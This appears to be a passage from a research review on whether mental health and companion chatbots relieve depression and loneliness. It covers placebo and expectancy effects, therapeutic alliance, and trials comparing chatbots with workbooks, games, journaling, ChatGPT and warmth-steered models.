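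According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot cared believed it did, 79% of those told it had no motives believed that, and 44% of those told it was manipulative believed that. People told that it cared rated its mental health advice more highly. They also tended to write to it more warmly, which made its replies warmer, and this effect grew during the conversation. What people were told had a larger effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

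The experiment therefore used the same software throughout, but the conversations could still differ. Researchers can change what patients believe about a pill without changing its chemistry. With a generative chatbot, a hopeful user may have a kinder and more useful conversation than a sceptical user, and any benefit from that conversation is due partly to expectancy and partly to the tool. Comparing mood before and after use would have helped to show whether this matters for depression, but the reported outcomes are ratings of the chatbot and the tone of the conversations.

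*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read a description of an AI companion as either having a mind or lacking one, then talked to it for 15 minutes. Both the description and participants' existing beliefs about AI affected how good a companion it seemed. Two people using the same app may therefore feel different degrees of companionship, depending on what they believe about it.

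### Checking in and opening up

Many tools prompt users to return every day. Someone who feels low may benefit from a regular evening routine, or from stopping to notice how the day went, regardless of what the app does next. The nearest evidence comes from drug trials for depression, where Enck and Zipfel report higher placebo response rates in trials with more study visits, in both children and adults. Trials with more visits may differ in other ways, and a clinic visit involves more attention than a phone notification.

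Software automatically records days of use, messages or minutes, but these records can't show that the routine helped. In a study by Stalujanis and colleagues, people who watched a green screen every day returned 97% of the questionnaires. They were earning course credit or a chance to win a tablet, so their persistence isn't evidence of benefit.

Disclosure means putting a worry into words for someone else. A chatbot invites it by asking questions, and some users may find it easier to tell a machine about something shameful. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) reproduces a list of ingredients that psychotherapies share, including catharsis and release of tension. Either could happen while someone types, before the chatbot replies.

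A writing task lets participants disclose without getting a reply, so comparing it with a chatbot can show what the replies add. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports a trial of a relationship-support chatbot with such a comparison group. Participants in the writing group rated statements such as "The writing task enabled me to explore the issue in depth". Their ratings could have been a useful measure of disclosure, but the researchers included the questions only to make the two conditions more alike and did not report the answers.

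### Feeling understood

A language model can refer back to what a user said, name the feeling behind it and respond at any hour. Users may experience this as empathy. If they also feel that they and the tool are working towards the same goal, they have something like a therapeutic alliance.

The usual measure of therapeutic alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory, which was designed for human therapists. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* explains that the inventory's short form gives separate scores for the bond, agreement on goals and agreement on tasks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an average score of about 3.6 out of 5 for Therabot, which it calls moderate. Users of another chatbot, XiaoE, reported a much closer alliance than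 people given an e-book, as expected, because an e-book can't agree on goals with its reader. Most of the other trials in that review didn't measure alliance directly and asked about satisfaction or usability instead.

Alliance with an AI forms quickly. In *Anna vs. Judith*, people with social anxiety received one of two therapies delivered by AI. They gave high alliance ratings in the first week, averaging about 22 points on a six-item scale, and the average rose only to about 25 by the fourth. Gratitude for getting better can't explain much of a score that is high after a week, but hope or politeness could.

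It is harder to establish whether the alliance makes people better. People who are improving may rate their helper more kindly, and people who get on easily with others may both form alliances and recover sooner. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers want a strong theory and evidence that the alliance changes before the symptoms do, that a stronger alliance brings more improvement, that no third factor explains both, and that changing the alliance experimentally changes the outcome. They conclude that neither the alliance nor any other common or specific factor in psychotherapy has met all these criteria.

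Warmth can be tested experimentally. Enck and Zipfel describe a trial of sham acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome in which some acupuncturists followed a script for 20 minutes of attentive conversation. This doubled the placebo response on most outcomes. The trial concerned bowel symptoms rather than low mood, and warmth may matter more from an acupuncturist than from an app. But the trial changed how practitioners behaved, so it provides stronger evidence than a correlation between alliance and improvement.

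Feeling understood also depends on who people think is responding. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, cite two studies of this. When laypeople didn't know who had written answers to everyday mental health problems, they rated ChatGPT's answers at least as authentic, professional and practical as human answers. When researchers revealed the source, ratings of the human answers rose, while ratings of the AI answers hardly changed.

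### Pleasing the researchers

Participants may also report more improvement than they feel. They may be grateful for free help, want the study to succeed, or think that a low score would be rude to people who have been kind. Some may also feel loyal to the companion tool itself. An app that congratulates users on their progress and then asks them to rate their mood makes it awkward to give a low rating.

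A user who rates their symptoms one step too low on two of the nine PHQ-9 questions lowers their total by 2 points, which is about the smallest change that patients notice. If people on the waiting list have no reason to do the same, the whole 2 points will look like a benefit of the tool.

This bias is different from a placebo effect, because the person's mood hasn't changed, but Blease (2018), in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, counts biased reporting as part of the placebo response. The CEQ can't detect the bias, since people who want to please the researchers may inflate their ratings on that questionnaire too. Blinded interviewers, like those in the mindfulness trial by Williams and colleagues, can't rule it out either, because they rely on what participants tell them.

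### A trial that misled people about the source

In the most informative experiment on belief so far, Hlynsson and colleagues recruited 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by other people. Five groups got the same nine-week, nine-part online CBT programme, which included exercises in facing feared situations, and a sixth was put on a waiting list. Four of the five treated groups also got written feedback on their homework about once a week, while the fifth got none. Humans wrote the feedback for two groups and a language model wrote it for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and misled the other.

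Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students near the end of their clinical training, wrote the human feedback without knowing what each participant had been told. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback. A licensed psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent but never changed any.

Before randomisation, 349 people filled in the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire (CEQ) twice, once imagining feedback from a human and once imagining it from an AI. On average, they gave human feedback 35 points and AI feedback 30. Most of them (74%) found human feedback more credible, while 14% found AI feedback more credible.

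This preference had no detectable effect on outcomes. The main outcome was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where lower is better. Participants started at about 40. At the end, those told that an AI was writing to them scored 0.73 points lower than those told it was a human, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.52 lower to 4.06 higher. Those who actually got AI feedback scored about 1.1 points higher than those who got human feedback (3.68 lower to 5.90 higher). Whether people were told the truth about the source made no detectable difference either. Alliance ratings followed the same pattern.

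At the end of the trial, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). This test is too narrow to show that belief doesn't matter.

| Actual author | What participants were told | People randomised | Average rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |

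Most people told that their AI feedback came from a human evidently had doubts. Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which was ethically necessary but probably made the deception less convincing. Across the groups, being told "human" instead of "AI" changed the average rating of the source by only 20 points out of 100. The researchers also asked about the source only once, after treatment, when people may have been judging it partly by how well the treatment had gone.

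Believing that an AI wrote the feedback is also different from believing that the treatment won't work. All four groups knew that their CBT programme was real. Hlynsson and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which people with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Those who believed it was a placebo with side effects responded at less than a third of the rate of those who knew what it was. That deception was about whether the pill was a treatment at all, so it probably changed people's hopes far more than a belief about who wrote their feedback would.

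The study was also small. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, leaving about 44 in each group, and only 96 of the 176 people due to get feedback completed the final questionnaire. Divided by the standard deviation of 11.07, the confidence interval for the effect of being told "AI" runs from 0.37 standard deviations worse to 0.50 better. That range includes an effect of 0.3, which is about the gap between waiting-list and usual-care trials of psychotherapy.

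The comparison between AI and human feedback is inconclusive for the same reason. The researchers wanted to show that AI feedback was worse by no more than 3.32 points, but the interval for their main comparison extends to 5.91. They didn't register the trial until April 2026, the month recruitment ended, so readers can't check from the registry entry that they chose this margin before seeing any data. One of the three researchers has received fees from OpenAI.

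The feedback may also have had no effect. People who worked alone ended up at 24.4 on the anxiety scale, and people who received feedback at 26.2. The adjusted difference was 0.96 points in favour of working alone, with an interval from 6.60 points in favour of working alone to 4.69 points in favour of feedback. If the messages helped nobody, it could hardly matter who wrote them. But only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, so a moderate benefit from feedback remains possible.

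The treated groups together did much better than the waiting list, by 13.6 points or 1.23 standard deviations. The difference doesn't seem to have depended much on a weekly message from anyone. The CBT exercises are an obvious possible cause, but the people who worked alone also had hope and a routine, while the people on the waiting list had no treatment and no reason to feel that it had begun.

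The trial also tested whether alliance comes before improvement. Among 86 people who got feedback, those with a stronger alliance in one phase of treatment had slightly lower anxiety in the next (p = 0.037), while anxiety didn't predict later alliance. This order is consistent with alliance reducing anxiety. However, the researchers warn that the result wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Their model also compares different people, so patients who were likely to do well anyway may have warmed to their correspondent sooner.

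The trial offers only indirect evidence about low mood. It excluded people with severe depression, and the average PHQ-9 score at the start was 8.8. Both feedback groups finished at about 6, and the adjusted difference was 0.49 points in favour of human feedback (from 0.99 in favour of AI to 1.97 in favour of humans), so a difference of more than 2 points is unlikely. A weekly note on someone's homework also differs greatly from nightly chats with a companion, where the sense of a relationship may matter much more. Since a psychologist approved every message, the result may not apply to an unsupervised tool.

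### When warmth is the treatment

So far, this report has treated hope, routine and warmth as non-specific causes. Researchers disagree about whether they also count as placebo, and the disagreement has unusually practical consequences for companion tools.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1986), in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry*, proposed a stricter definition of a placebo than the usual one of an inert pill. Blease illustrates it with the antibiotic amoxicillin. The drug's formula is a *characteristic* feature because, according to the theory of the treatment, it produces the cure. The pill's colour, bulking agent and price are *incidental*. A treatment is a placebo for a particular disorder if none of its characteristic features helps with that disorder. Whether something is a placebo therefore depends on the disorder and on a theory of how the treatment works.

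Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. One claims that its CBT exercises lift people's mood, and the other claims that its warm conversation does. A good trial then finds that the chatbot helps just as much without the exercises. On Grünbaum's account, the first company has been selling a placebo, while the second may have been selling a treatment, even though their customers benefit equally.

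The first company could change its theory after the trial, but it would then have to test the new one. To show that warmth is the active ingredient, it would have to compare its chatbot with one that is less warm but raises the same hopes and is used as much. Natural recovery, regression to the mean and polite answers can't be ingredients under any theory, because they aren't features of the chatbot.

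Psychotherapists have argued for decades over whether warmth is itself a treatment. The best-known case that it is comes from the psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. As Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers describe it, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then works in three ways. The relationship connects the patient with a caring person. An explanation of the problem, and of what to do about it, gives the patient hope. The techniques add to that hope and get the patient to do healthy things, such as seeing friends or thinking in more helpful ways. Wampold contrasts this with a medical model, in which each technique repairs a particular fault. In his model, a companion tool that offered real warmth and a believable plan would contain much of what makes therapy work, although it is debatable whether software can supply the genuine relationship he has in mind.

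Supporters of this view point out that different therapies tend to produce similar results. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers reply that this isn't always true. In one analysis, for example, CBT outperformed psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety by 0.56 standard deviations. Even equal results wouldn't prove this view, because two therapies can work equally well for different reasons.

The review also discusses an attempt to estimate how much different factors contribute to improvement in depression, using trials of supportive counselling without any special technique. About 33% of the improvement also occurred in control groups, counselling added 50%, and specific therapies added the remaining 17%. If that were right, a good listener would provide most of what a therapist can add. But the advantage of specific therapies over counselling depended heavily on which treatment the researchers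 favoured, and most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias. The review concludes that nobody can yet derive each factor's true share from such data.

Irving Kirsch, Wampold and John Kelley went further in 2016. They wrote that in medicine, placebo effects are those that don't come from a treatment's physical properties. Psychotherapy has no physical ingredient, so all its effects would be placebo effects, which they regard as absurd. They concluded that researchers can't control for placebo effects in psychotherapy and shouldn't try. Gaab (2022), in *The reasons for its effectiveness, however, remain in dispute*, is sympathetic to this view. He notes that researchers often weaken their placebo therapies by restricting conversation to subjects such as hobbies and television. He also cites Kirsch's remark that a therapy once used as a placebo sometimes becomes a treatment, and gives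 the example of interpersonal therapy, now an established treatment for depression.

Blease disagrees with Kirsch and his co-authors. Much like the 2018 consensus statement, she reserves "placebo effect" for improvements produced by particular mechanisms. Learning to question a gloomy thought is psychological too, but that doesn't make it a placebo effect. She thinks placebo-controlled trials of therapy are possible in principle but very hard in practice. In 2018, she suggested that avatars might one day make them easier by controlling the common factors. Chatbots now offer some of that control, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a feedback loop through which users can disrupt it.

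She also rejects the argument by Gaab and others, based on Grünbaum's definition, that psychotherapy risks being a placebo because it works mainly through common factors. Most schools of therapy regard empathy and a good alliance as necessary parts of the treatment, which makes them characteristic by Grünbaum's own test. Enck and Zipfel object to the definition itself because it predates most of the experimental research on placebos. They argue that expectation and past learning are now known to cause improvement, so it makes little sense to keep calling them incidental.

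Blease's reply to Gaab seems right for companion tools, since developers often advertise companionship itself. Her narrow definition of the placebo effect is also useful, but some cases are hard to classify. If a lonely man feels better because a chatbot seems to care about him, his improvement depends on both his belief about the chatbot and conversations that a green screen couldn't have provided.

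Researchers don't have to agree on what counts as a placebo before running a trial. Blease suggests that "control intervention" would be a less misleading name than "placebo" for what the comparison group gets. A report that a companion "did no better than placebo" could mean that it did no better than a blank app, or no better than another equally friendly chatbot. If researchers instead describe the control as an equally friendly chatbot with no exercises, readers can agree on what the trial found even if they disagree about whether to call that control a placebo.

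## AI tools tested against another chatbot, a book or an activity

Researchers have tested AI conversational tools against workbooks with the same exercises but no conversation, general-purpose chatbots without the therapeutic method, and activities such as word games, diaries, and chats about hobbies or politics. Therabot and Kai clearly outperformed their waiting lists, but tools compared with these alternatives have mostly shown little or no advantage in mood after several weeks. Whether that counts against a tool depends on what the control had in common with it.

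### Books and workbooks

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four trials that compared a chatbot with reading material. The earliest, from 2017, tested a scripted version of Woebot among US adults aged 18 to 28. Its control group got an e-book of mental health information from the National Institute of Mental Health. A trial in Argentina compared Tess, a scripted chatbot, with an educational e-book. Another compared XiaoNan, a CBT chatbot, with self-help reading among 83 Chinese students. The fourth compared XiaoE, another Chinese CBT chatbot, with an e-book and a general chatbot.

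A chatbot can reply to the user, ask how the day went and offer exercises, while an information e-book only gives facts about depression. If the chatbot does better, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could the higher hopes that people may have for a new app. Using an e-book as the control therefore removes hardly more from the measured benefit than using a waiting list, although nobody has to wait for help.

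None of these four trials is in the review's pooled estimate for depression. Three reported their results in a form that Shao and colleagues couldn't combine with the others, and too many students dropped out of the Tess trial.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared the app Limbic Care with a much more similar control. In the app, a language model takes users through CBT exercises, suggests suitable ones and chats about their feelings. The control group got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises in the same order. Therapists at Limbic, which makes the app, wrote the workbook, modelling it on materials from the UK's National Health Service. Because both groups got the same CBT, the trial tests what the conversation adds.

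The researchers randomised 540 US adults who had raised depression or anxiety scores and weren't in therapy. They left out nine people in the workbook group who had used both products. The table gives the averages over six weeks.

| | App (322 people) | Workbook (209 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Change in PHQ-9 score | −2.67 | −2.68 |
| Change in GAD-7 score | −2.46 | −3.13 |

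People spent nearly four times as long with the app as with the workbook, but their depression scores fell by the same amount. McFadyen and colleagues first planned a non-inferiority trial, which sets in advance how much worse the new treatment may do and still count as good enough. They then analysed it as a superiority trial, which tests only whether one treatment is better. A non-significant result in such a trial doesn't show that two treatments are equal, but the confidence interval here is narrow enough to be useful. In the statistical model, PHQ-9 scores fell 0.05 points a week faster with the app, with a 95% interval from 0.05 in favour of the workbook to 0.15 in favour of the app. Over six weeks, that makes a difference of 0.3 points, with a range from 0.3 in favour of the workbook to 0.9 in favour of the app. Even the top of that range is less than half of the 2-point difference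 that patients notice.

The workbook group started 0.8 points higher on the PHQ-9, so regression to the mean would lower its score by roughly an extra 0.2 points, too little to change the conclusion. Different expectations don't seem to explain the result either. App users found their product easier to use and more personal, but the two groups' ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly.

It is much less clear whether either product helped. McFadyen and colleagues counted only 90 people in the workbook group who spent at least five minutes on it and viewed at least six pages, although about 21 others may have read it on paper, untracked. Most people barely opened the workbook, so it can't have caused much of the 2.7-point fall. In the digital trials that Tong and colleagues pooled, control groups improved by about 1.8 points in the first eight weeks, or two-thirds as much.

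McFadyen and colleagues argue that the materials caused some of the improvement, because scores fell by more than is typical on waiting lists and because heavier users improved faster in both groups. The link with use is weak evidence, as it was in the Ash pilot. The timing of the questionnaires supports their view better. Participants answered the baseline questionnaire several days after the screening one, so some of the regression to the mean should already have happened by then, leaving less of it to explain the later fall. A third group without any materials would have shown whether the materials helped.

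### Games and diaries

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomised 183 people to text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are closer to a daily chat with a companion than reading a workbook is, because both groups had a daily routine on a screen. The groups also answered the same surveys and got the same pay. However, word games offer no company and give people little reason to expect a better social life, so any advantage for Replika could have come from the companionship or from the hope of a better social life.

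Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. They didn't measure depression as an outcome. If the groups were about equal in size, a 95% confidence interval for a simple difference in final scores would extend roughly 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. They also didn't select participants for loneliness, and those with a full social life had little to gain.

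*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a more favourable result from a week-long study. On four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to a chatbot than people in the control condition. Loneliness also fell in the control condition, which the paper attributes to the repeated measurements. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it excluded anyone who dropped out because they disliked the chatbot.

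These two studies don't necessarily conflict. The week-long study measured loneliness just after a conversation, while Guingrich and Graziano asked about it once a week with a questionnaire on how people usually feel. Someone can feel less lonely after a ten-minute conversation every day and still feel just as lonely in general.

Journaling is a closer control than a word game because it also lets people put their troubles into words. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the journaling group wrote about a topic. The chatbot group began the same way, then got a reply and carried on talking. Any benefit over journaling could come from the replies or from excitement about talking to an AI. The paper concludes that the conversations improved well-being, but it measured how people felt at that moment, not depression, and a better mood after one conversation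 may not last until the next day.

### Another chatbot

If the control is also a chatbot, both groups type, get replies and may feel that something is listening. Two British trials compared MYLO, a rule-based chatbot that helps people work through a problem, with another chatbot, ELIZA. One recruited students at the University of Manchester, and the other recruited students and university staff. Both used the depression and anxiety sections of the DASS questionnaire.

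Shao and colleagues' combined estimate for depression is g = 0.165, slightly in ELIZA's favour, but the 95% interval runs from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's. The interval is so wide partly because the statistical method allows for how little two trials can show about variation between trials. The trials therefore do not show whether MYLO's method helps.

ELIZA is also a more demanding control than its age suggests. It turns users' statements into questions and invites users to say more, so they can still unburden themselves. If unburdening themselves is what makes people feel better, they can get that benefit from ELIZA too.

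The XiaoE trial had two control groups, one given an e-book and the other a general chatbot. In principle, comparing XiaoE with the general chatbot shows what the CBT adds, and comparing the general chatbot with the e-book shows what chatting adds. But the first follow-up came after one week, so half of the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covers had passed before students started using anything. This probably made the differences between groups look smaller than they were. The follow-up at one month doesn't have this problem.

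A Japanese trial by Yokotani and colleagues (2025) comes closest to the invented example, in which one group used the tool, another used a plain chatbot and a third waited. It tested a chatbot based on the Unified Protocol, a form of CBT for a range of emotional disorders, among university students. Of its four groups, one only chatted and another was on a waiting list. The students reported their depression on the ODSIS scale after eight weeks, with a follow-up at 12 weeks.

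Because all the groups came from the same randomisation, this design can separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of chatting without comparing different trials. However, the researchers had specified the comparison with the waiting list in advance, and Shao and colleagues use that comparison. It does not show whether the protocol has any benefit beyond that of chatting.

### A therapy bot against ChatGPT

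In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy. This short therapy spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps people find a small step that would improve things. In each session, ChatMind asked what the problem was and what the person hoped for, then guided them towards such a step.

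The analysis included 147 adults. Kuta and colleagues asked 44 of them to complete three ChatMind sessions a week for three weeks. They asked another 60 to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes, and the remaining 43 only answered questionnaires. The table shows the results as d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative values favour the chatbot named first in the column, except for well-being, where positive values do.

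| Outcome | ChatMind against assessment only | ChatGPT against assessment only | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Depression (ODSIS) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
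| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

On the PHQ-9, ChatMind beat assessment only by 2.67 points and ChatGPT beat it by 2.47. It is tempting to conclude that the therapeutic method added nothing, but the trial was too small for that. The group sizes alone are enough for a rough check. When the true difference is small, the standard error of d is approximately

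√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = √(1/44 + 1/60) ≈ 0.20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.39. Around a difference of −0.03, that gives −0.42 to 0.36. Only 28 ChatMind users and 36 ChatGPT users completed the final survey, and with those numbers the interval widens to −0.52 to 0.46. The published interval, from a model that uses everyone's data, lies between the two.

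The intervals extend nearly to a moderate effect (0.5) in both directions. ChatMind could be anywhere from 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse than ChatGPT on the PHQ-9. If ChatGPT really does improve scores by about 2.5 points more than assessment only, adding the therapeutic method might double that benefit or remove most of it.

Kuta and colleagues didn't design the trial to detect a difference of this size. They based their sample size on an earlier trial of solution-focused therapy with human therapists and calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect a d of 1.24. A difference that large is unlikely between two chatbots that both discuss people's problems. The researchers call the study a pilot and its findings preliminary.

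The ChatGPT group's instructions matter even more for interpreting the result. Kuta and colleagues told these participants to talk to ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them, so both groups discussed their troubles with a responsive language model. ChatGPT may well have suggested small steps too, since people who describe a problem to it usually get advice. The main difference between the groups was ChatMind's session structure. To find out whether conversation itself helps, the trial would have needed another group that talked to a chatbot about something else, such as films or cooking.

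Use of the two products also differed. In the ChatGPT group, 38 of the 60 participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 17 of the 44 in the ChatMind group, who needed a promotional code to access the app. These figures aren't quite comparable, because ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their sessions, while ChatMind recorded when a session began. Low use might have hidden a benefit of ChatMind's method, but when Kuta and colleagues looked only at people who had completed the study as intended, ChatGPT users had slightly larger falls in depression. Those people had selected themselves, so this is weak evidence either way.

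The comparison with the third group is open to question too. By the definitions used here, this group was on a waiting list, although Kuta and colleagues call it an assessment-only control. Everyone in the trial got access to ChatMind after the three weeks, and participants must have known this because it was the only reward for taking part. The researchers also told the third group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during those weeks, although people outside a trial are free to do so.

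This group's PHQ-9 scores rose by 0.64 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Its failure to improve isn't surprising, because the trial had no minimum score for entry and so should have had little regression to the mean. The two chatbot groups improved by about 2 points. A before-and-after study would have estimated ChatMind's effect fairly accurately, unlike in the Limbic trial.

The benefit over the control group is also less certain than it looks from the PHQ-9 figures. On the ODSIS, which measures how severe depression is and how much it interferes with life, neither chatbot had a significant advantage. ChatMind's PHQ-9 result had a p-value of 0.046 after correction for multiple tests, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The comparison of ChatGPT with the control group wasn't among the planned hypotheses, and Kuta and colleagues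 didn't correct it for multiple testing.

The participants weren't typical of people with depression. Many joined through advertisements or VOS, a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. They weren't in psychiatric treatment, and most felt positive about AI. People like this might respond well to any chatbot, which would improve both products' results relative to the control group and make it harder to show that one was better than the other.

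### Changing the subject

Researchers can test whether talking about troubles matters by giving everyone a chatbot and changing only the topic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers asked a representative UK sample of 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies and interests.

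Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on a combined score. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The score combines ten questionnaires, including a short version of the PHQ and others on anxiety, job satisfaction and current mood, so it doesn't measure depression alone. About 6% to 8% of participants got worse by crossing the threshold for possible depression on the two-item PHQ-2, or the equivalent threshold for anxiety, at similar rates in all groups.

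GPT-4o's advice affected what people did in both groups. At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had received advice about hobbies. People who followed the advice had better well-being in both groups, but this may only be because motivated people do more and feel better. Taking up a hobby is also very similar to what people with depression do in behavioural activation, so a chat about hobbies may be a mild treatment. That would make any advantage of personal advice harder to detect.

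Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Its results do suggest that, in the general population, one session of personal advice has no lasting advantage over one friendly chat. People with low mood who use a companion every evening could respond differently.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal topic, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest chose their own. The researchers also varied whether people typed or spoke, and how expressive the chatbot's voice was.

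Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not depression. With time spent chatting held constant, people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who chose their own topics. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Both differences were statistically significant but too small to matter much. Loneliness fell a little across the whole study, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain this, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

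*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a later paper on the same 28-day trial of 981 participants, so counting the two papers as separate trials would count these people twice. It adds one outcome, whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues, and refers readers to the earlier paper for the others. The share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people with personal topics and stayed at around 20% among those with non-personal ones. This isn't evidence about mood, because people can come to prefer a chatbot without becoming any happier.

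Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with a human stranger as the control. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI above the human only if they had said they preferred an AI. In an automated analysis, the AI's replies were equally empathic whether or not participants had preferred it, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies. If a trial advertises an AI companion, most volunteers will presumably want one, and a human listener or a workbook will be at a disadvantage.

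### Making the chatbot warmer or colder

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied both the topic and the chatbot's manner. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half UK policy.

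Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made its replies more relationship-seeking, with jokes, expressions of feeling and friendly interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model was writing made the replies warmer, and subtracting it made them more formal. The researchers used five strengths, and 297 people in a separate test confirmed that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength increased, without becoming less coherent. This is a more precise control than another company's chatbot, which would differ in many other ways.

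The researchers combined short questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into a single score for emotional health. After four weeks, the effects of the warmer and colder versions on this score differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). If the PHQ-9 behaved like the combined score, warmth could plausibly have improved it by at most about a quarter of a point.

People found the warmer versions of the chatbot more engaging, felt more understood by them and were sadder when the conversations ended. If greater enjoyment or attachment were enough to improve emotional health within a month, that improvement should have shown up here.

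Unexpectedly, people who discussed their feelings for four weeks ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). To see whether this meant harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people in a separate study who had only one conversation with the AI during the month. The feelings group did about as well as the people in that study, and the policy group did slightly better. That suggests a missed benefit more than harm, but the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

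The participants were members of the public, and many had little low mood to relieve. They had not sought out a companion, and they talked only briefly with a much weaker model than today's best. Someone who is depressed and has nobody else to talk to might benefit more from a warm reply. Still, it would be unwise to assume that warmth explains why Kai and Therabot users did about 2 and 4 points better than people on the waiting lists.

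The timing of the measurements may explain why users' accounts and trial results can differ so much. People felt 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale just after talking to a warmer version, but this increase faded over the month. A user who judges a companion by how they feel when they close the app could say that it helps, even if their depression score a month later is no lower than it would have been with a colder chatbot.

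## What pooled analyses of chatbot trials show about the comparator

Most of the trials that compared a chatbot with a book, a game or another chatbot were too small to distinguish a useful benefit from none. Meta-analyses combine trials to get a more precise answer, and they can also show how much the kind of control matters if enough trials have used each kind. Several appeared in 2026, and on average chatbots reduced depression more than the control conditions did. Their results differ on whether the kind of control makes a difference, and two of them found roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

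### The overall averages

Effect sizes below are for depression unless stated otherwise, and positive figures favour the chatbot. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 trials with 7,401 participants and found a g of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46). That is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5.

Two reviews covered only chatbots that deliver CBT. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled effect size of 0.55 in 27 trials of adults with at least mild symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 0.40 in 10 trials.

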